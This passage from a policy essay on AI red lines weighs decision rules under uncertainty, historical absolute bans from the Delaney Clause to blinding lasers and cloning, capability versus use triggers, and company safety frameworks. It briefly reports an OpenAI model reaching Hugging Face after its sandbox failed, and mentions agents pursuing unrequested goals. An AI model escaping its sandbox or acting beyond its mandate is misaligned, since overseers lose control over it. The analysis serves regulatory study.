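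Gardiner considers only credible threats. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging credibility on scientific grounds, including whether a threat has precedents or close analogies and whether the account of it is coherent. He says a threat may be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never happen. If that is right, regulators can exclude fantasies without first estimating probabilities. Excluding a threat arguably amounts to giving it a probability of zero, but it is easier to judge whether a danger has a credible mechanism than whether its probability is 0.5% or 2%, and only the second judgment decides the case in the first table.

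The same standard has to apply to the harms of the ban. One possible harm is that the banned system turns out to be needed for defence. That possibility meets the standard fairly easily for AI agents that attack networks, because defenders already look for the weaknesses that attackers exploit. It is much less plausible for a system that deceives its own designers. Applying one standard to the harms of the system and the harms of the ban often does more to answer the paralysis objection than arguing about how cautious to be.

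The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime case for maximin. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. He also argues that this estimate has some basis, because each step towards such an outcome has precedents. AI already beats people in narrow fields, some systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and more capable species have wiped out others. But if the 10% figure is good enough to use, maximin is unnecessary, because permission in the first table then has an expected value of −91 and ordinary weighing also favours the ban. The precedents are better suited to showing that the threat is credible enough to include in the table, which doesn't require a probability estimate.

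A table can also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that anyone using these rules must specify the possible states of the world in advance. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a weighted residual state for everything the decision maker failed to list. It draws on Grant and Quiggin, who argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks will underestimate the cost of the less familiar option. Suppose the listed states favour permission by 5, and an unlisted surprise would cost at least 1,000 more under permission than under a ban. The ban is then better if the residual state has a weight above 0.005. However, that weight functions much like a probability and is no easier to defend. Some surprises could also favour permission, as the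 defence case would have for anyone who stopped at the first table.

### Bans and the alternatives

A credible threat of catastrophe whose probability can't be estimated doesn't automatically justify a red line. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI and concludes that the worst case would justify regulatory intervention without conclusive evidence. That intervention need not be a ban. Tokson likewise supports "meaningful regulation" and gives the example of a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers.

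Waiting is another alternative. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the expected cost of wrongly blocking an AI innovation with that of wrongly allowing it. In this model, the regulator should block the innovation if wrongly allowing it would cost far more, and allow it if the reverse is true. In between, she should wait and monitor, for instance by letting companies test the system on a limited scale for a limited time. Calculating expected costs requires probabilities, so the model can't by itself settle a case where they are unknown. Testing may supply the missing evidence, but it is reasonable only if a failure during the test would be small and reversible.

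Some researchers favor robust decision making, which means choosing an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures instead of looking for the best one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this approach because policies built on one set of assumptions tend to fail when those assumptions are wrong, or end in deadlock when governments can't agree on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) agrees that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertain and dangerous cases, but warns that the suitability of these alternative methods for the most advanced AI is largely untested.

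Climate researchers have gone further because they have models to compare. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates how far each candidate policy falls short of the best one in 100 states of the world, and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Minimax regret can also be used in AI training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an adversary that picks the training levels on which an agent's expected regret is largest, while the agent learns to keep that regret small. Governments considering a red line have no stock of tested futures comparable to the adversary's levels, so they have to agree on which futures to include before they can apply either rule.

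## What earlier absolute bans show

Governments have already imposed absolute bans on cancer-causing food additives, germ weapons, nerve gas, blinding lasers and human cloning. The history of these bans gives some evidence about whether people will keep to an absolute ban once it becomes inconvenient, which decision theory can't predict. For each ban, it helps to know what triggers it, why governments made it absolute, whether outsiders can detect a breach, and what happened.

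### The Delaney Clause

The closest legal match to an AI red line is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958. Under it, officials may never treat a food additive as safe if tests show that it can "induce cancer in man or animal", regardless of the dose or the additive's usefulness. Congress wrote almost the same words into the rules for colour additives in 1960.

The clause is named after Congressman James Delaney, who objected when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. "That door should be slammed shut and locked," he told a House hearing, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Scientists testified that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, made the same case for the colour clause. He said officials could use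 their full judgement in deciding whether a substance caused cancer in test animals, but then had "no reliable basis" for choosing a safe amount. On Flemming's account, the FDA could judge q, the probability that a dye has the dangerous property, but not r, the probability that harm follows.

Legislators also thought they were giving up very little. Delaney said colour additives had no value "except so-called eye appeal". They expected to revise the ban if the science changed, and Flemming promised that his department would ask Congress for the power to set safe doses once it had a sound basis for doing so.

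By 1986 the FDA thought it could estimate the danger, and it approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, without going to Congress. A panel of government scientists estimated that the lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA claimed an inherent power to disregard any risk below one in a million, and the consumer group Public Citizen sued.

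In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted the risk estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that a one-in-a-million risk is about what a person runs by eating one peanut every 250 days, if the peanut contains the permitted level of a natural toxin. American courts usually let agencies ignore trivial matters, under a doctrine called *de minimis*. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had heard and rejected a proposal to let officials permit minute amounts.

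A trivial risk to each person can still cause some deaths across a country. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced the worst-case risk from Red No. 19, about 27 would have developed cancer from it over their lifetimes. For Orange No. 17, the same calculation gives about a one in 80 chance of a single case. The FDA was right that the orange dye was practically harmless, but the case for ignoring the red one is a little weaker than a risk of one in nine million suggests.

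The FDA also argued that a dye doesn't legally "induce cancer" if its risk to people is trivial, even when it gives animals tumours. The judges rejected this because defining the trigger that way would have made the ban depend on the size of the risk again. In 1984, another court had accepted a narrower argument and allowed Green No. 5, which contained a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. The legality of a product could therefore depend on whether officials tested the whole dye or its ingredients.

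The most serious criticism in the D.C. Circuit ruling is that the clause could make people less safe. It bans only carcinogenic dyes outright, while other toxic dyes face a more flexible test. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a toxic one with a risk of one in 10 million, doubling the risk. The judges found no sign that anyone had raised this problem with Congress.

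### How better detection made the rule stricter

The Delaney Clause became stricter as laboratory tests improved, although Congress didn't change its wording. A substance counts as a food additive if it gets into food from packaging, even by accident. Suppose a plastic bottle leaks one part per billion of a carcinogen into juice. In the 1950s most laboratories could measure only parts per million, so they would have found nothing and the bottle would have stayed on sale. By the 1990s they could routinely measure parts per trillion, and the same bottle would have been illegal, although it was no more dangerous to drink from.

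The limit of detection had worked as an unwritten tolerance, and it fell about a millionfold in four decades without a vote. Officials were also testing more substances. According to industry figures in the dye case, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, but by 1978 they knew of 37, plus more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals. The industry added that these included vitamins C and D, so a strict reading could outlaw a healthy diet. The judges found that argument exaggerated, partly because the law exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe.

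A capability ban that sets no minimum size of effect would have the same problem, because better testing would bring more AI models under it even if the models and the danger stayed the same.

In *Review of S. 1442* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, listed better detection first among its reasons for re-examining the clause. It then conducted 50 interviews for *Regulation of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* (1981). Most experts liked the principle of keeping carcinogens out of food but thought the clause impractical, and they gave quite different suggestions for fixing it.

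Congress had exempted carcinogenic livestock drugs from the ban if approved tests found no residue in the meat, so the exemption shrank as the tests improved. When the FDA asked whether it could treat a very small residue as no residue, the Justice Department (1995) advised that it could not, even if the amount was below the level the FDA considered a significant risk. A decade earlier, the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* had described the FDA as replacing a rule against any risk with one that accepted minimal risk.

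The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could allow some carcinogenic pesticide residue on raw food, but the clause applied if processing concentrated the residue above the raw-food limit, so a pesticide could be legal on a tomato and illegal in tomato paste. In 1988 the EPA classified four pesticides as carcinogens but kept its approvals, arguing that the risk was negligible. According to GAO, the agency generally defined negligible risk as one in a million or less. The EPA also cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that strict enforcement might ban some pesticides while leaving riskier ones in use. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1992 that only Congress could change the system.

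The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might now be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Congress responded in August 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause (Cross, *The Consequences of Consensus*). The act set the same standard for raw and processed foods, a "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result, which relaxed the rule for processed food but tightened it for raw food. Until then, the EPA had also considered the need for an "economical food supply" when setting raw-food limits, and the new law largely ended that (Mintzer and Osteen, 1997, *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*).

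Congress took 38 years to relax the clause for pesticides but acted much faster on saccharin. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener after it caused tumours in rats. Diabetics and dieters protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months and kept extending the suspension. An absolute ban was much harder to keep for something millions of people used every day than for lipstick dyes.

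### Red No. 3

The colour clause remained in force after the 1996 reform. In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to revoke approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Two studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. The FDA (2025) told the public that the way the dye causes these tumours "does not occur in humans", and that the evidence doesn't support claims that the dye puts people at risk.

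In its order in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA found that Red No. 3 met its ordinary safety standard, "reasonable certainty of no harm", which Congress had also chosen for pesticides. The agency estimated the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the highest dose that did not cause the relevant harm in rats at 35.8. (The FDA calls this a 210-fold margin, though those two figures imply about 143.) It still had to revoke the approval, because the clause applies "regardless of the probability, or risk, of cancer".

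Here a ban clearly overrode a finding of safety. When a commenter asked the FDA to consider alternatives to revoking the approval, the agency replied that it had no discretion to do so. The ban probably does little harm, because few people need cherry-red food and manufacturers can use other colours. How much harm it does depends mainly on whether the replacements are safer.

The ban also went partly unenforced. By 1990 the FDA had concluded that the dye caused cancer in rats, and it stopped manufacturers from using the dye in cosmetics. But it left a 1969 approval for food in place for another 35 years, until campaign groups petitioned for its removal. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of medicines have a year longer.

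### Germs, gas and lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the ban depends on purpose, the same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The preamble justifies the ban on moral grounds, calling the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The United States also had little to lose by joining, since President Nixon had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

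The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments suspected a breach but couldn't prove it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the leak came from military work. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the convention as proof that Cold War rivals could cooperate. They did reach an agreement, but the Soviet Union broke it for years.

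The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines weapons partly by purpose, but it adds inspections. States declare their stocks and certain factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, for research, medicine and protection, and this limit is much easier to check than the country's intentions. Member states have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

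Inspectors can't count weapons that a government hides. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators later blamed its government for a 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The proof came only after the attack had killed dozens of people. The chemical treaty has still done better than the biological one, because its routine inspections make large-scale cheating harder.

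In October 1995, members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. No army was known to have used one in battle, although a Chinese firm had already offered one for sale. The members justified the ban on grounds of cruelty, because a soldier blinded for life suffers long after he has stopped being a threat. Armies could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind somebody by accident. The protocol has no inspectors, but nobody has confirmed a use of the banned weapons in battle since. That may be partly because armies didn't want them much.

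### Human cloning

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Later that year the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, declared that reproductive cloning of humans was contrary to human dignity. The Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in 1998, and many countries passed their own laws.

Safety alone gave a strong reason to delay human reproductive cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a similar failure rate in people would have meant many miscarriages and possibly disabled children. In 1997 a US presidential commission relied mainly on safety when it proposed a ban that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The objection that copying a person violates human dignity supports a permanent ban, because better technique wouldn't answer it.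 Congress never passed the temporary ban, and the United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning.

The UN's 2005 declaration on cloning was much weaker than the Global Call's organisers make it sound. It isn't binding, and states split 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions, largely because they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. A breach would be fairly easy to prove, since a genetic test could show that a child was somebody's clone. A company called Clonaid claimed such a birth in 2002 but never offered a test. Nobody has confirmed a case, though the technical difficulty may have deterred doctors as much as the law did.

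### Autonomous weapons

Talks about autonomous weapons began after a UN human rights expert raised the issue in 2013. They moved under the conventional weapons treaty in 2014, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg. The treaty's members decide by consensus, and in 2021 Russia, the United States and others blocked negotiations on a binding text, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Activists considered a separate treaty among willing states, the route they had taken with landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats objected that a ban signed mostly by countries without such weapons would do little good.

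In Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules on machines that kill without human control, but the proposal failed, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports. The 128 parties agreed instead that experts would spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend whether to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations the month before.

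The same consensus rule did not stop the protocol on blinding lasers, so it can't be the whole explanation. Armies want autonomous weapons far more than they wanted blinding lasers, and activists say drones that choose their own targets have already struck in some conflicts. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. A breach is also harder to see, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval could look exactly like one that doesn't. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that public information doesn't always establish how large a part people played in a given attack.

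Supporters of a treaty no longer ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. The Red Cross wants to prohibit those that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Cordula Droege of the Red Cross still described these limits as "red lines that should never be crossed", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. It would be fairly clear which weapons a ban on targeting people covers, much as with the laser protocol. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because somebody has to decide how much uncertainty about a weapon's behaviour is too much.

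The separate route also looks less secure than it did in 2021, when A News reported that landmines were "practically outlawed worldwide". In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

### What the lasting bans have in common

| Ban | Trigger | Authors' main reason | Can outsiders detect a breach? | What happened |
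|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Additive causes cancer in people or animals | Nobody could set a safe dose | Yes, by testing | Still covers dyes; Congress exempted pesticide residues |
| Biological weapons | Agents without a peaceful purpose | Moral repugnance | Rarely; no inspectors | Secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Purpose, with limits on quantity | Excluding any use of poison in war | Often, at declared sites | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria used sarin |
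| Blinding lasers | Weapon designed to blind permanently | Cruelty | Partly, from the design | No confirmed use in battle |
| Human reproductive cloning | Creating a cloned person | Dignity and safety | Yes, by genetic test | No confirmed case |
| Autonomous weapons (proposed) | Attack without human control | Civilian safety and accountability | Often not | Talks extended to 2028 |

The bans on blinding lasers and cloning have the best records. Both cover something narrow, and both came before an army or an industry depended on it. People gave up little because they could still do most of what they wanted by other means. The Delaney Clause fits this pattern, since it lasted for dyes but not for saccharin or pesticides. The laser and cloning bans have no inspections, so inspection isn't essential, but it seems to matter more when a state has a strong reason to cheat.

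On this evidence, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would have a good chance of lasting, because it is narrow and few generals want to give up the decision. A ban on AI agents that can break into computer networks looks more like a ban on autonomous weapons, because armies and security firms already value such agents and an inspector couldn't easily tell a defensive agent from an offensive one.

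Five adopted bans are very few to generalise from. Only two have no confirmed breach. Even if the five were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They aren't a random sample, because people remember successful bans more easily than failed ones. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany argued that cylinders weren't projectiles.

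## Choosing the trigger: capability as a stand-in for harm

Every prohibition has a *trigger*, the fact that brings it into force. Drafters seldom use the harm itself as the trigger, and instead use a *proxy*, a measurable fact that stands in for the harm. The Hague declaration, for example, banned a kind of projectile, although its drafters feared gas. The scientists and campaigners who propose AI red lines often choose a model's capability as the trigger. Testers can measure capability early, but it is several steps away from anybody getting hurt.

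### From capability to loss

Suppose a model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network and locking its records. That ability harms the hospital only if someone with access to the model intends to attack with it, the developer's safeguards and the hospital's defences both fail, and the break-in causes a loss. The table compares one year of such a model on the developer's own servers with one year as a free download whose users can remove the safeguards. The figures are invented and count only attacks that nobody could have carried out without the model.

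| Link | On the company's servers | Free to download |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Present | Present |
| Access | 1 million users | 20 million users |
| Intent (1 user in 100,000) | 10 attackers | 200 attackers |
| Failed safeguards | 1 time in 5, leaving 2 attackers | Always, leaving 200 attackers |
| Failed defences (1 time in 20) | 0.1 break-ins | 10 break-ins |
| Loss (£50 million per break-in) | £5 million | £500 million |

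A test of the model's skill would give the same result in both columns, although the download does a hundred times the damage. If hospitals fixed their software so that one attack in 200 succeeded instead of one in 20, the expected loss would fall tenfold in both columns, but the model would be exactly as capable as before. The links between capability and loss determine r, defined earlier as the probability of harm from a system that has the capability. It is about 9.6% on the company's servers, where each of the ten attackers has a 1% chance of success, and almost 100% for the download.

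Regulators have a good reason not to put the trigger at the end of this chain. The company knows roughly how many users it has, but the figures for intent, safeguards, defences and loss are guesses. If each of these four guesses could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 81 either way. The £5 million could then be anything from about £62,000 to £405 million.

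The chain changes slightly when no person intends an attack. Access then means the AI agent's own access to the internet, and intent becomes the chance that the agent tries something nobody asked for. When OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face in July 2026, the sandbox was the safeguard that failed.

### Four places to put the trigger

A drafter can base the trigger on a model's capability, its use or the final outcome. She can also base it on something earlier, *compute*, which is the amount of calculation used to train the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting, but the model is not banned.

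| Trigger | When it acts | What a regulator can check | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before or during training | Records of chips and training time | Large models with no dangerous skill | Small models that learned from large ones |
| Capability | After training, before release | Tests of the model | Capable models that attackers can't reach | Weak systems that people use at scale |
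| Use | When someone sells, deploys or misuses the system | Contracts, logs and conduct | Forbidden uses that happen to do good | Secret misuse, and harm that no user intended |
| Outcome | After the loss | The damage, and AI's part in it | Accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented | Harm that nobody traces to AI |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that compute is easy to measure and even to forecast but is a very poor guide to risk. They would use it only as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and would make capability, which is a better guide, the main trigger for safety measures.

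### Why drafters choose capability

The strongest reason to use capability as the trigger is timing. The developer of the hospital model can test it while the only copy is still in the laboratory, whereas bans on uses and outcomes usually take effect later.

Early action matters most for a model that people can download. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close attackers' accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can do none of this for copies that other people hold, so the decision to publish is the last one that the developer or its regulator controls.

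It is also easier to supervise a few developers than millions of users, and every product built on a model inherits the model's abilities. A capability test doesn't require anyone to estimate how many criminals there are or how good hospital security is. Koessler and colleagues think risk would be the better measure in principle, but they recommend capability thresholds because they think nobody can yet estimate risk reliably.

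### What governments have prohibited so far

National lawmakers' prohibitions mostly apply to uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which is counted as one. None of the 20 hosts a company that builds the most advanced models. The study draws on laws, draft bills, strategies, guidance and other official texts that governments had published by 30 July 2026, and it leaves out defence and national security. It records an absence wherever a complete search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

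Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 (71%) address a use, 24 (19%) a capability and 13 (10%) an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with only a fifth of the capability prohibitions, or roughly five. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions. None of the 127 states a level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

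The pattern probably reflects the tools lawmakers already had. Schwab and colleagues note that prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety law already offered a vehicle. Middle powers also can't license or tax the companies that build the models, so they naturally regulate what people do with those models at home. The study excluded the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample. Because they made one record per section, the counts measure how much governments have written, not how strict the rules are.

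Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that enforcement waits for harm because most prohibitions concern uses. The EU's Article 5 forbids companies to put certain systems on the market, so an official can act against a nudification app before it harms anyone. Their figures on detection are more worrying. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no way to detect a breach, a much higher share than among the conditional bans. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing, whereas conditional bans usually have a supervisor.

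### What a capability trigger gets wrong

The skills that a capability ban targets are often useful for defence too, and for the hospital model the loss to defenders can decide whether a ban is a good idea. Suppose hospitals already face 40 ordinary attacks a year, and one in 20 succeeds, costing £100 million in total. If hospitals could use the model to find their own weaknesses, only one attack in 40 would succeed. If the model stayed on the company's servers, hospitals would face 42 attacks and lose £52.5 million, so a ban would leave them £47.5 million worse off. If a model with the same capability were free to download, they would face 240 attacks and lose £300 million, so a ban would save them £200 million.

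A capability trigger also misses weak systems that people use on a large scale. For example, a test for expert-level skill would not flag a model that writes fraudulent messages no better than an average swindler. But if criminals send 50 million of these messages and one recipient in 10,000 loses £2,000, the total loss is £10 million, twice the expected loss from the hospital model on the company's servers. A ban on using models for fraud would at least apply to the criminals, although someone would still have to catch them.

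A model's capability also depends on the tools and software around it, so Jackson and colleagues consider whole systems. OpenAI's description of its highest cyber level in *Path to Astra* likewise covers what a model can do "with the right tools and access". Suppose a developer publishes a model that breaks into one in 1,000 simulated networks, well under a limit of one in 100. A year later, a stranger releases a program that lets the model scan code and retry failed attacks, and the rate rises to one in 20. The weights haven't changed, but the system is now over the line and the developer can't recall the copies. The ban's drafter has to decide in advance whether the developer broke it on the day of release, the stranger broke it a year later, or nobody did.

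Finally, developers may tailor their models to the measure, and some measures make this easy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability thresholds based on *perplexity* and other evaluations. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

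Perplexity gives one number for any model, but it measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ in whether they can explain how to make a nerve agent. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stop just short of a perplexity threshold and make the model more capable in other ways. OpenAI has published its scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Some researchers argue more broadly that any precise line drifts away from the real risk.

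### Company frameworks: thresholds with a way through

Most leading AI companies use something between a flat ban and a full weighing of harm and benefit. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company has to add safeguards, and it may continue once they are good enough. The 2024 Seoul commitments take this form, with an exception for risks that are "adequately mitigated".

In the chain above, a company using this kind of framework looks at capability to decide when to act and at safeguards to decide whether to proceed. Suppose the hospital model reaches the threshold, and its developer improves the filter so that one attacker in 100 gets through instead of one in five. The expected loss on the company's servers falls from £5 million to £250,000. A flat ban would apply despite the improvement, while a regulator weighing everything would count it and then compare the remaining loss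 with the benefits. Under the framework, the company counts the improvement and must judge whether one in 100 is good enough, officially without considering how profitable the model is.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model at the *High* level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the *Critical* level could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new attack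 on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

A Critical rating also requires OpenAI to halt development, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the halt can end without any change in the model. The rating does not ban release, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity.

"Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached. A group of OpenAI's safety managers reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the rules commit OpenAI to little about how sure it has to be, and that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical models. Under an earlier test version of the framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and could continue developing only those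 that scored "high" or below. These fixed ceilings look more like red lines, but OpenAI did the scoring, and better safeguards could bring a model back under the ceiling.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version with High and Critical levels, which dates from April 2025, still applied in late October 2026, although OpenAI had said in August that it was preparing another. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described an additional check. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review compares the combined protections with the model's capabilities and access, so it doesn't rest on capability alone. Altman and Brockman's proposal would extend this approach across companies, requiring proof of sufficient safeguards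 at each successive threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model reliably.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a similar structure, though companies revise these documents often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a series of capability thresholds that triggered different responses. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection against misuse and model theft at higher levels of capability. Google DeepMind mostly used a single critical threshold for each danger, and a model that reached one had to go through a safety review before launch. A single threshold is simpler to apply but gives less warning than a series.

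Most of these thresholds are stated in words, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on them. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is an exception. It is crossed when a full generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. This is precise, but it is closer to an outcome than to a capability, because the company could be sure it had crossed the threshold only months after doing so. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* say that the companies' definitions would need to be harmonised and strengthened.

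### Setting a threshold from an estimate of risk

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether companies' capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. They proposed starting from a *risk threshold*, a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. For each plant, the UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries combine a fixed upper limit with weighing costs against benefits below it. Between that limit and a lower one, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

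Under the proposal, a company or regulator sets the risk threshold, maps the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, and then finds the level of capability at which the risk would pass the threshold. Suppose the hospital model may cause an expected loss of at most £1 million a year. On the company's servers, two attackers a year get past the safeguards, and each successful attack on a hospital costs £50 million. The loss stays within the limit only if attacks with the model's help succeed at most one time in 100, which testers could check on a simulated hospital network. For the download, with 200 attackers, the limit is one in 10,000. A single capability threshold for both would be far too strict for the model on the company's servers or far too lax for the download.

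Koessler and colleagues list several advantages of setting limits on risk. A company that fixes its limit beforehand can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Regulators who measure risk in one unit, such as expected deaths, can be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Considering likelihood may also loosen thresholds that are too tight, because companies in 2024 seemed to ask mainly whether a model could cause a disaster, not how likely that was.

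The main objection to risk estimates is that they are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make them low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and they expect companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits on risk.

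Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on how to make the estimates. The code of practice under the EU AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody listed. Jackson and colleagues describe one response, which is to trace each route to harm systematically and report a range of risk with stated assumptions instead of a single probability.

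Thresholds derived this way also go out of date. If the number of people who want to attack hospitals doubled, the limit for the model on the company's servers should fall from one success in 100 to one in 200. Of the 12 companies in the December 2025 comparison, ten scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes, such as attackers becoming more capable.

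## What would show that a line has been crossed

When a ban depends on a capability, somebody has to find out whether a particular model has it. As in the earlier malware example, one success shows that the model does. Failures are weaker evidence that it doesn't, and their strength depends on how many there are.

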